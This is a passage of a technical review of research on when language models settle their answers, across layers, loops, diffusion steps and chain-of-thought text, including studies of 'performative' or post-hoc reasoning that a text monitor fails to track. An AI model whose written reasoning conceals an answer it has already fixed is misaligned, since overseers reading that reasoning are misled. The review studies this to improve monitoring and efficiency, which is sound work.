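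The accuracy limit also lets some models lose a larger share of their correct answers than others. On GSM8K, Llama2-7B lost four of its 21 correct answers per hundred questions and still met the limit, while Llama4-Scout lost three of 85. Qwen2-7B's 24% on MMLU is about what guessing among four options would give, so we can learn little about early exit from that result.

### Is the oracle really an upper limit?

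Wei and colleagues present their oracle's savings as the most that early exit could achieve. But their oracle uses the cosine similarity between the intermediate and final scores of the whole vocabulary, whereas the oracle of Schuster and colleagues checks whether the top token matches. Cosine similarity can be low even when two sets of scores give identical predictions. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at an intermediate layer and 1, 0 and −1 at the output. Softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so both sets give the same probabilities. Their cosine similarity is only 0.63, well below all but one of the thresholds in the oracle tests, so the oracle usually wouldn't exit at this layer.

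An oracle that exited as soon as the top token was right would lose no accuracy when the model always picks its top token, and it might skip far more layers. In the coding example from Elhoushi and colleagues, which also used the unadjusted output head, such an oracle could have skipped about a quarter of Llama 7B's layers. That was a single prompt on an older model, but a quarter is much more than 4.69%.

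The unadjusted head is a further limitation, because a low similarity may come from late settling or from a failure of the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues found less reliable on some models than on others. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to measure how close a state was to being directly readable, rather than what later layers would turn it into. That is the right measure for an exit system with no extra training, though Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning or added output heads can improve early exit.

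### Dense, mixture-of-experts and state-space models

A dense transformer uses all the parameters in every layer for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A state-space model replaces attention with a fixed-size summary that it updates at every new token.

Wei and colleagues compared one model of each kind. Similarity to the output rose most smoothly with depth in the dense Qwen3-8B. It was lower in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They judged the state-space model Mamba-Codestral-7B least suitable for early exit. They suggest that mixtures of experts reach the final decision in deeper layers, and that in state-space models each layer's state is closely tied to what later layers do with it. They didn't test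 either explanation, and because they compared only one model per architecture, any difference could equally come from training data or another design choice.

Their own scores for other models don't follow this order. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture of experts, yet it has the highest score. Llama4-Scout, also a mixture of experts, scores 0.47, and a 7-billion-parameter Mamba2 model scores 0.48, both slightly above the dense Llama3-8B.

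GPT-OSS-20B's high score is hard to interpret. Its cosine similarity to the output was high and stable across layers, but its ten top-ranked tokens kept changing. In Hu's logit-lens comparison of six models, it settled later than the other five. The similarity could stay high if most tokens' scores share a large component that hardly changes, even while the few leading tokens keep swapping places. The oracle skipped more layers in this model than in the others, but that doesn't show that the model's top token settles early.

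### Size, pretraining and instruction tuning

Within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families, larger models mostly had higher scores. Having more layers doesn't raise the score by itself, since the skip ratio is a fraction of the total layers. Wei and colleagues think larger models have more redundant layers, and that developers often distil smaller models from larger ones, which makes the smaller models denser. They expect early exit to work best in dense models with more than 20 billion parameters. But the oracle tests include no dense model of that size, so the actual saving in such models is unknown.

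The decline across generations is clear only in the Llama family. The score fell from 0.52 for Llama2-7B to 0.44–0.46 for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. In the Qwen family, the score rose from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B.

Wei and colleagues tracked Pythia-12B through pretraining using saved checkpoints. At first, similarity to the output rose roughly linearly from layer to layer. By step 143,000, it had a long, low plateau in the middle layers and rose near the end. They infer that training moves the important decisions into the last layers. However, Gu and colleagues saw a similar decline in logit-lens readings of two other models, and it mostly disappeared when they ran the states through the remaining layers. The plateau may show only that the middle layers stop representing tokens the way the output head does.

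Instruction tuning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B. The logit-lens scores approached the output later in the tuned model than in the base model. Tuning adjusts what the model finally writes, so it may mostly change the last layers. It could also change the middle layers in ways the lens can't decode. Wei and colleagues compared only one pair of models. Training can also have the opposite effect. Llama3-8B scores 0.46, but the version that Elhoushi and colleagues trained to exit early scores 0.54.

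On Qwen3-8B, the similarity curves were much alike for all four datasets, and Wei and colleagues conclude that early-exit patterns depend mainly on the model rather than the task. But their curves average over every token, which can hide differences in the few tokens that matter most. Kaplan's thresholds for an acceptable exit varied widely with the kind of text, so the task may still matter a good deal to a real exit rule.

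### Models that repeat the same layers

A looped language model passes each token through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next one. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, which normally make four passes, or loops. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48. Huginn, another looped model, has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. Ouro receives the prompt once, and each later loop works only on the state carried over from the previous loop. Huginn starts from a random state and receives the prompt again at every loop.

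Decoding intermediate states is less of a problem in looped models, because every loop ends at the same layer and training fits the output head to that layer's states after different numbers of loops.

That advantage holds only at the end of a loop. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) decoded Huginn's state after every layer on 100 arithmetic questions, using the logit lens and a "coda lens" that first runs the state through the closing layers. The rank of the eventual token rose and fell with every loop. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded the same state as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the block's first layer, the logit lens mostly gave numbers and the coda lens gave words like "answer". The closing layers normally receive output only from the fourth layer, which would explain why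 the coda lens works there.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that the lens's linear maps also fail in looped models, at loop boundaries in Ouro and beyond about two loops in Huginn.

### How many loops does an answer take?

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, read the predictions of eight looped models at the end of every loop. For each answer token, they recorded the first loop after which the top-ranked token never changed, the looped counterpart of the saturation layer. In the Ouro models and two others, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 76% to 89% of answer tokens had settled by the end of the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% had settled by then, and it took 8 to 11 of the model's 16 loops to reach 90%.

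Loops differ in length, which makes this contrast look larger than it is. One loop of Ouro-1.4B is 24 layers. Huginn's first reading comes after only eight layers, including the opening and closing ones, and by loops 8 to 11 it has run 36 to 48 layers. Loop length can't explain the whole contrast, because Rec-OLMo settles most of its tokens in the first loop, after 14 layers.

The early settling in Ouro also seems to conflict with its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested the models with different numbers of loops, including more than the four they used in most of the training. (OlympiadBench is a set of competition-level problems, and the "Thinking" models had extra training to reason in text.)

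| Accuracy (%) by number of loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 39.3 |

A model with one loop solves almost none of the competition problems, even though most tokens settle in the first loop. Olszowiec and colleagues measured settling by reading each loop along an answer that the model had already written with all its loops, but a model that stops after one loop has to continue from its own mistakes. If each token had an independent 85% chance of matching the full model's choice, all 20 tokens in a run would match only 4% of the time. The tokens that settle late may also be the ones that matter most.

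Early agreement is much lower on a test that calls for a single yes-or-no answer. Zhu and colleagues asked Ouro-1.4B whether pairs of Quora questions meant the same thing, a task with many ambiguous cases. Only 36.1% of the answers after the second loop matched those after the fourth. They take this as evidence that the loops help determine the answer instead of rationalising one already fixed. But two random series of yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. Agreement of 36% suggests that the model tended to give one answer at loop 2 and the other at loop 4, regardless of the question pair. Such a shift changes the decision but needn't involve further reasoning about the questions.

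### When the answer is fixed but the scores keep moving

In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73% to 88% of the total change in the output distribution came after the top token had settled. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) explains how the top token can stay the same through such large changes. Suppose options A, B and C have scores of 3, 2 and 0, which later become 4, 2 and 2. C has gained 2 points relative to B, which is more than A's original lead of 1, so we can't rule out a new top option from the size of the change alone. But A's lead has grown to 2, because B gained nothing and C started too far behind.

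In general, let $g_b$ be the winner's lead over competitor $b$, and $u_b$ the number of points by which $b$ later gains on the winner. The winner stays in front if

$$\min_b\,(g_b - u_b) > 0.$$

A test based only on the largest relative change has to allow for the closest competitor making the largest gain. Luo and Yu applied both tests to completed runs of Huginn and Ouro-1.4B on 32 questions from each of two multiple-choice datasets. Taking account of which options gained confirmed the final answer earlier, by an average of 22% to 34% of the total depth. This method can't serve as an exit rule because computing $u_b$ requires the final scores, but it explains why rules that exit only once the scores stop changing tend to exit late.

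How much the hidden state moves is an equally poor guide to whether the answer has settled. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. By that standard, only 10% to 19% of Ouro-1.4B's states settled, although most of its answer tokens were fixed in the first loop. Nearly all of Huginn's states settled, yet its top prediction changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token.

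The predictions were about as stable on hard problems as on easy ones. In every model, the number of times the top token changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics dataset. Huginn was an exception on plain arithmetic, where the changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

Later loops can also make predictions worse. On prompt text, where the true next token is known, the Ouro-Thinking models were usually most accurate after one or two loops. In the 1.4-billion version, later loops corrected a wrong first prediction for 7.0% of tokens and changed a correct one to a wrong one for 9.1%. The same loops greatly improve the model's answers to competition problems, so solving a problem benefits from more loops than predicting its text does.

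### What does a learned gate detect?

Ouro also has an exit gate, a small component that learns when to stop looping. After loop $t$ it gives a probability $e_t$ of stopping there if the model hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop $t$ is

$$q_t = e_t\prod_{j<t}(1-e_j),$$

and the model exits once the sum of these probabilities reaches a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the overall probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, and a threshold of 0.7 stops the model after the third.

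Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages, first together with the model and then separately, to judge whether another loop would reduce the prediction error. After both stages, the gate reached 66% accuracy on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% after the first stage alone. A simple rule that stopped when the hidden state changed little came within one or two points of the fully trained gate.

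In later tests, the gate had no consistent advantage over simple rules. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) compared it with rules based on confidence or on how much the prediction or hidden state had changed. For two Ouro models on six benchmarks, they used separate validation data to choose the best simple rule. That rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the 12 cases and used fewer loops in seven, but it did both in only three. Most differences in accuracy were under one point.

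The gate may not identify which questions need more loops. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares it with a random assignment that gives each depth to as many questions as the gate does. The gate did better in only one comparison, solving 88% of the questions against 86.1%, a difference well within chance for 50 test questions. This doesn't contradict the MMLU result, because Zhu and colleagues let the gate choose a depth for each token and compared that with giving every token the same depth.

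Choosing a depth for each token can still help. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that doing so gives both Ouro and Huginn higher accuracy on GSM8K than a fixed depth with the same average number of loops. But its scheduler needs at least two loops with the trained gate and three with a rule that compares successive states, so it can't benefit from tokens that settle in the first loop.

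Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro models for six loops and found that the gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top token had settled. With the usual four loops, the gap can't be more than three.

### How training a gate changes the model

A gate can also affect how early a model settles, because many looped models use its probabilities to weight the training loss. If $q_t$ is the gate's probability of selecting loop $t$ and $\ell_t$ is the prediction error after that loop, training minimises $\sum_t q_t\ell_t$ plus a penalty that keeps the probabilities close to a chosen distribution. A loop that the gate rarely selects therefore gets little training.

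Popescu and colleagues separated these two roles of the gate in small models that solved arithmetic problems with up to ten operations. Each model had four layers and could loop up to six times. They trained some with a gate and others with fixed weights that favoured the early loops. With a simple rule that stopped when the top answer was far enough ahead, the fixed-weight models reached 95% accuracy in an average of 1.38 loops. Models with a comparable linear gate needed 2.80.

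They then froze the trained models and fitted new gates. The new gates worked well on a fixed-weight model but did not improve one trained jointly with a gate. The main problem was therefore the intermediate predictions that joint training had produced, which a better stopping rule couldn't fix. Because the models shared an architecture, this is stronger evidence for an effect of training than a comparison between released models can give.

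In extreme cases the gate learns to stop after the first loop every time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that this can happen early in training, after which the later loops receive no training signal and the model becomes an ordinary transformer. The problem isn't visible in the training loss while it is happening. A token may therefore exit after one loop because training failed, even if it would have benefited from more computation.

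### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and predicts all of them at once, rather than writing one token after another. It keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again, and repeats until no masks remain. Each step runs through all the model's layers, so an answer settling before the last step isn't evidence about the layer at which any one prediction formed.

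In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how early the right answer appeared in LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model. On GSM8K, they recorded the first step at which the top-ranked tokens matched the correct answer. That step depended heavily on which predictions the model masked again.

| Positions masked again | Right answer seen by 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
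|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Least confident, with "Answer:" added | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The order of masking may not be the only cause. With the least-confident rule, the model wrote its 256 tokens in blocks of 32, so it couldn't write an answer near the end until it had finished the earlier blocks. With random masking, it worked on all 256 positions together. Adding "Answer:" marked a place for the answer from the start, which probably explains much of its effect.

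All three rows include only cases where the finished text contained the right answer, so they leave out cases where that answer appeared early and then disappeared. They also record when the answer first appeared, which can be before it settled, as in the Canberra example.

Li and colleagues used these results to build Prophet, a stopping rule based on the gap between the two highest scores at each position of the answer. Once the average gap is large enough, Prophet fills in all the remaining tokens in one step. The required gap shrinks as decoding proceeds. Prophet reduced the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4, with little loss of quality. *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules* (2025) also adjusts its threshold as decoding proceeds. *Just on Time* (2026) decides when to stop separately for each position, so tokens that seem stable can stop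 early while others continue to change.

In ordinary transformers, answer tokens tend to settle at later layers than the words around them. Li and colleagues found the reverse across the steps of a diffusion model, where answer tokens changed less often and stabilised earlier than those of the worked solution. In one GSM8K problem with "Answer:" added, the right answer became the top prediction at step 88, while parts of the reasoning before it were still changing.

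## When a model reasons in text, is the answer settled before it is written?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before it gives its answer. Each token passes through every layer, so an answer can settle both across the layers within one token and across positions in the text. Suppose a model takes 500 tokens to decide whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra. At token 50 the next word may well be "the", so a lens that predicts the next token reveals little about the eventual answer. Researchers therefore train probes to predict the final answer and apply them at many points in the text.

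In some studies a probe can decode the answer before the model writes any reasoning, but in others it can do so only at the very end.

### Reading the answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B, on questions with four options. At many points in each chain of thought, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

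- An attention probe takes a learned weighted average of one layer's hidden states up to that point and predicts a letter from it.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose a letter at once.
- A text monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the words so far and either predicts the letter or answers that it is too early to tell.

The researchers scored the probe, the forced answer and the monitor against the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing this. They measure how performative the reasoning is by how much more accurate the probe or the forced answer is than the monitor. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the company where most of the researchers work, adds that the term does not imply deception.

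On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor lagged. Averaged over all positions, DeepSeek-R1's probe was right 88.0% of the time. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

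Boppana and colleagues quantified this by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two benchmarks differed much less. Comparing slopes can miss a gap that never closes, because the measure would be zero if the probe were right 90% of the time throughout and the monitor 30%. In these data the monitor does catch up, so the measure mostly reflects how far behind the monitor started.

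The size of the gap also depends on the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question and to abstain unless the text clearly favored one option. If the monitor had been allowed to solve easy questions, it could often have predicted the model's answer from the question alone. So the gap on MMLU shows that the text doesn't clearly indicate the answer early on, but part of the gap arises because the answers are predictable from the questions.

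The same worry applies to the probe, which might work out the answer instead of reading it. As a control, the researchers trained a probe on random labels, and it predicted only 28.2% of the model's answers. But random labels teach a probe nothing that applies to new questions, so this one would have failed whether or not the original probe was working out the answers itself. Forced answering is better evidence, because it involves no training and was also accurate early on.

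DeepSeek-R1 changed course, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", less often in responses where the probe's confidence in its answer stayed high throughout. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, that confidence never fell below 90%. These responses contained 0.020 changes of course per paragraph, compared with 0.045 in the others. Hesitation in the text is therefore a sign that a response is uncertain overall, although a particular "wait" did not reliably coincide with a shift in the probe's output.

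### A jump partway through

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in the answer it gives after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise,

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

Every chain of thought has a largest rise, so the definition alone doesn't show that models commit suddenly. But when gpt-oss-20b solved competition mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. It came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset. In Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, it came after only 13% to 23% in most cases. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often passed through other answers, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped them. These intermediate answers tended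 to recur across separate attempts at the same problem.

Scalena and colleagues excluded all cases where the model answered correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They would probably have excluded the "New World Order" question. Their results therefore show when an answer settles on questions where reasoning helps, but provide little evidence of how often it settles before the reasoning is written.

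They also tested whether the text after the boundary matters by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. Changing half of the numbers lowered these rates to 27% and 72%, respectively.

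They call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. This description fits the milder test better than the harsher one, where altering the later text changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison between errors before and after the boundary is also uneven. The model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the errors came after the boundary, but when they came before it, Scalena and colleagues had removed all the later text, so the model had no chance to notice and correct the errors.

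### Before the first word of reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, placed their probe at the last token of the prompt. They used five small Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, which are chat models without special training in reasoning, and asked them to think step by step before answering yes-or-no questions. The probe is the difference between two average hidden states,

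$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}},$$

where the averages cover prompts that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". A new prompt gets a higher score the more closely its state points along $w$.

The AUC is the probability that a prompt that led to "yes" scored higher than one that led to "no", and guessing would give 50%. It was at least 98.8% for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 69% to 88% for logical deduction. Reasoning helped most overall on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

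Cox and colleagues then added multiples of $w$ to the hidden states while the model wrote. This reversed correct answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. However, they added $w$ at every token, including the answer itself, so $w$ may have influenced the answer directly. In the one reasoning model they tried, steering rarely changed the answer.

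The models usually didn't need their written reasoning to reach an answer, but the reasoning could still change even a highly predictable one. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model, even though the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly.

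### Answers that appear only at the end

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found much less foresight on multi-step tasks. Their Tele-Lens is a small trained network that uses the model's own unembedding to predict the final answer from a single hidden state. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on their 12 tasks.

In one task, the model counts through a sequence of digits in its reasoning to decide whether a particular digit occurs an even or odd number of times. When one digit was left to count, the Tele-Lens gave the eventual answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model. The models could have looked one digit ahead, since the whole sequence was in the prompt, but there was no sign of this in the readings.

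On commonsense questions and MMLU, the answer became readable near the start of the reasoning. These early readings were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early readings reflect a rough impression of the answer and not a plan for reaching it.

A decision about whether to act can also form late. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the conversation's text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976. For a version of the model fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, the AUC was already 0.997 at the prompt, so a probe at that position can detect a decision if the model has formed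 one.

The figure after the reasoning may be high simply because the conclusion is already in the text. If the model has just written that it should stay silent, its hidden state contains that conclusion. Mendi and Bent warn that probes at the end of a chain of thought may recover what the model wrote instead of the computation that led to it.

### Correct answers inside failed reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used activation patching instead of probes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B school mathematics problems twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the hidden state of one reasoning token into the same layer at the end of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue.

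The two models solved 8.7% and 19.8% of the problems when they answered directly, and 84.6% and 89.2% when they used reasoning. For 99.5% and 99.7% of the problems, at least one transplanted state led to the correct answer. These problems included nearly all those on which the written reasoning had failed.

The phrase "at least one" matters because 150 reasoning tokens and 17 layers allow 2,550 possible transplants per problem. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed for over 99% of problems. The transplants actually succeeded much more often, roughly 20% to 35% of the time depending on the layer, and random vectors of the same size reproduced only 20.7% of the successes, so the content of the transplanted states does matter. But finding a transplant that works requires knowing the right answer, which the model doesn't have to go by.

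The transplant may also restart the reasoning rather than supply the answer. States from verbs and names worked best, and often led the model to write out a new solution. States from numbers and other mathematical tokens tended to produce a short answer that was rarely right. Transplants from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0% in Llama). If the states carried a finished answer, we would expect later transplants to succeed more often.

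*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) follows up on this work and finds that a linear probe can distinguish the states that work from those that don't. The two groups therefore differ systematically, but the difference could still be in their ability to start a good solution.

### The final answer or the next word?

A chain of thought usually names several candidate answers. Suppose a model writes "It could be Sydney, but the capital is actually Canberra." Just before each city's name, the hidden state has to contain whatever produces that name. A probe that detects only the candidate about to appear would therefore predict the final answer correctly just before "Canberra", and would appear to have detected a decision.

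Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities by training two probes at the same position, one to predict the candidate the model will name next and the other to predict its final answer. Their synthetic task has several candidates that play identical roles in the problem, so superficial features don't reveal the answer. They used only responses that ended with the right answer, and read the model's state just before it first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it hadn't yet named the right one.

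For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time, and the second identified the final answer 22.1% of the time. Guessing would have given 23.4% and 18.6%. The two baselines differ because the next candidate is always wrong here, which leaves one option fewer. With $K$ candidates, the gap between the probes after correcting for guessing is

$$\Delta = \Big[\mathrm{Acc}(\text{next}) - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\Big] - \Big[\mathrm{Acc}(\text{final}) - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big],$$

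or about 0.70 for this model. (Where $K$ varies, they average the baselines.) For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.575. The pattern held in Qwen3.5-4B from layer 20 to the last layer, 32, so it isn't confined to the layer that has to produce the next token.

They also probed for the final answer as the model approached its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, the probe was right 18.2% of the time, which is chance level. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. If the probe were reading a lasting decision, its accuracy should not drop so quickly once the model has written the answer.

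The probe might have been too weak to detect the answer earlier. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the states. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy from 22.1% to 31.7%. The probe could still have missed a weaker signal or one in a different form.

An exploratory intervention gave a similar result. It replaced the layer-20 state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. However, the swap affected only one position at one layer, and the model could still use everything else it had written.

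On MMLU, the order reversed. The table compares the main results.

| | Synthetic task | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| Reasoning | Explanation requested in the prompt | Built-in thinking mode |
| Positions | Just before the first wrong candidate | Wherever the next option named differs from the final answer |
| Probe reads | One hidden state | Nearly all hidden states so far |
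| Responses | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |
| Next candidate, points above baseline | 73 | 23 |
| Final answer, points above baseline | 3.5 | 63 |

On MMLU, the probe predicted the model's final answer at 40 points above the baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. A probe that solved the questions itself would have favoured the correct answer. This also makes it less likely that the similar probes of Boppana and colleagues solved the questions themselves.

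Nearly everything else changed along with the model, so Han and colleagues don't say what caused the reversal. Even the comparison between the two probes means something different on MMLU. The final answer is the same throughout a response, so a probe with access to all earlier states can find it once and repeat it, while the next option is harder to predict because it keeps changing.

They tried to separate the causes by testing both models on both tasks with the same kind of probe. On the synthetic task, the probes for the next candidate failed to train properly, so there were no usable results for either model. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 36 points at layer 19. Since the same model produced both orders, the choice of model is probably not the whole explanation. But this result is exploratory, because they changed their rules for that test after an early check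 failed.

### Task, position and probe

Task difficulty is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement between studies, because results differ between easy and hard tasks even within studies that use the same method for both. Cox and colleagues could predict answers about anachronisms much better than answers to logic problems. Xu and colleagues could read commonsense answers early, but not whether a count was even or odd. Boppana and colleagues applied probes trained on MMLU directly to GPQA, so poor transfer might explain part of the contrast between the two benchmarks, but forced answering showed the same contrast without a probe.

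How difficult a task is depends on the model. MMLU is harder for smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and probes decoded their answers less accurately, averaging 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 73.4% for the 32-billion one. Scalena and colleagues, however, found that the model family mattered more than the task. They had already removed the questions that the models could answer without reasoning, which probably narrowed the range of difficulty.

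The type of probe can matter just as much. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, the attention probe was right 88.0% of the time, but a linear probe on a single state was right only 31.9% of the time. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model does not maintain the answer at every token. An attention probe at token 300 can also use the states at token 20 or in the question, so it shows that the answer is readable by token 300, but not that the state at token 300 contains it. Han and colleagues' single-state probe at the end of the prompt was right on 26.6% of MMLU questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But the Tele-Lens of Xu and colleagues also reads one state at a time, and it did detect early answers on MMLU, so the type of probe can't explain all the differences between these results.

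Which confounds apply depends on where the probe is placed. At the end of the prompt, the model is about to start its explanation, not name an option, so an imminent mention of the answer can hardly explain what Cox and colleagues found there. The confound is more serious for late signals. When the Tele-Lens finds "odd" just after the last digit, the model may have only just worked out the answer, but it is also about to write it, and a probe for the final answer can't separate two events so close together.

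Forced answering interrupts the model, which can itself affect the answer. Mendi and Bent found that cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more, so some of the effect came from the disruption rather than the lost reasoning. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe's did not. A forced answer is the one the model would give if stopped at that point, which may differ from the one it would reach if it continued.

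### Stopping the reasoning early

If an answer has settled, the remaining reasoning is a cost that a system could avoid. Boppana and colleagues stop once their probe is confident enough and take its prediction as the answer. Goodfire reports these results, which for DeepSeek-R1 use a threshold of 95%:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved on MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Tokens saved on GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% |
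| Share of full accuracy kept on MMLU | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| Share of full accuracy kept on GPQA-Diamond | 100.8% | 98.2% |

A probe can reach high confidence in an answer before the model has settled on it. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in one option reached 90% while DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was based on Python 2. The reasoning then addressed the difference between the versions, and the model changed its answer. Stopping the model at a 90% threshold could have ended its reasoning too soon.

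Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when the model had reached its final answer, and stopped the reasoning once the probe had detected this for several sentences in a row. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, stopping after one such sentence saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five saved 26% and kept 98%. This rule works with open-ended answers because the model writes its answer after the reasoning is stopped. But like the rules of Dong and colleagues, it could transfer poorly to a new task. On logic puzzles, it saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy dropped from 97% to 86%.

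The decision whether to reason can also be made at the start. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens, then skipped the rest of the reasoning if the Tele-Lens already gave a concentrated prediction. This method skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the even-or-odd problems. Average accuracy fell by 0.03 points, but the method skipped only 2.8% of the reasoning across all tasks.

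All these rules test whether an answer has settled, not whether it is correct. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to estimate whether Qwen3-8B's reasoning on hard mathematics problems would end in the right answer. They then restarted failed attempts from many intermediate points to find where the model could no longer reach the right answer. In some attempts, a single step made recovery almost impossible. At the end of 81% of these attempts, the probe still estimated at least a 50% chance of a correct answer.

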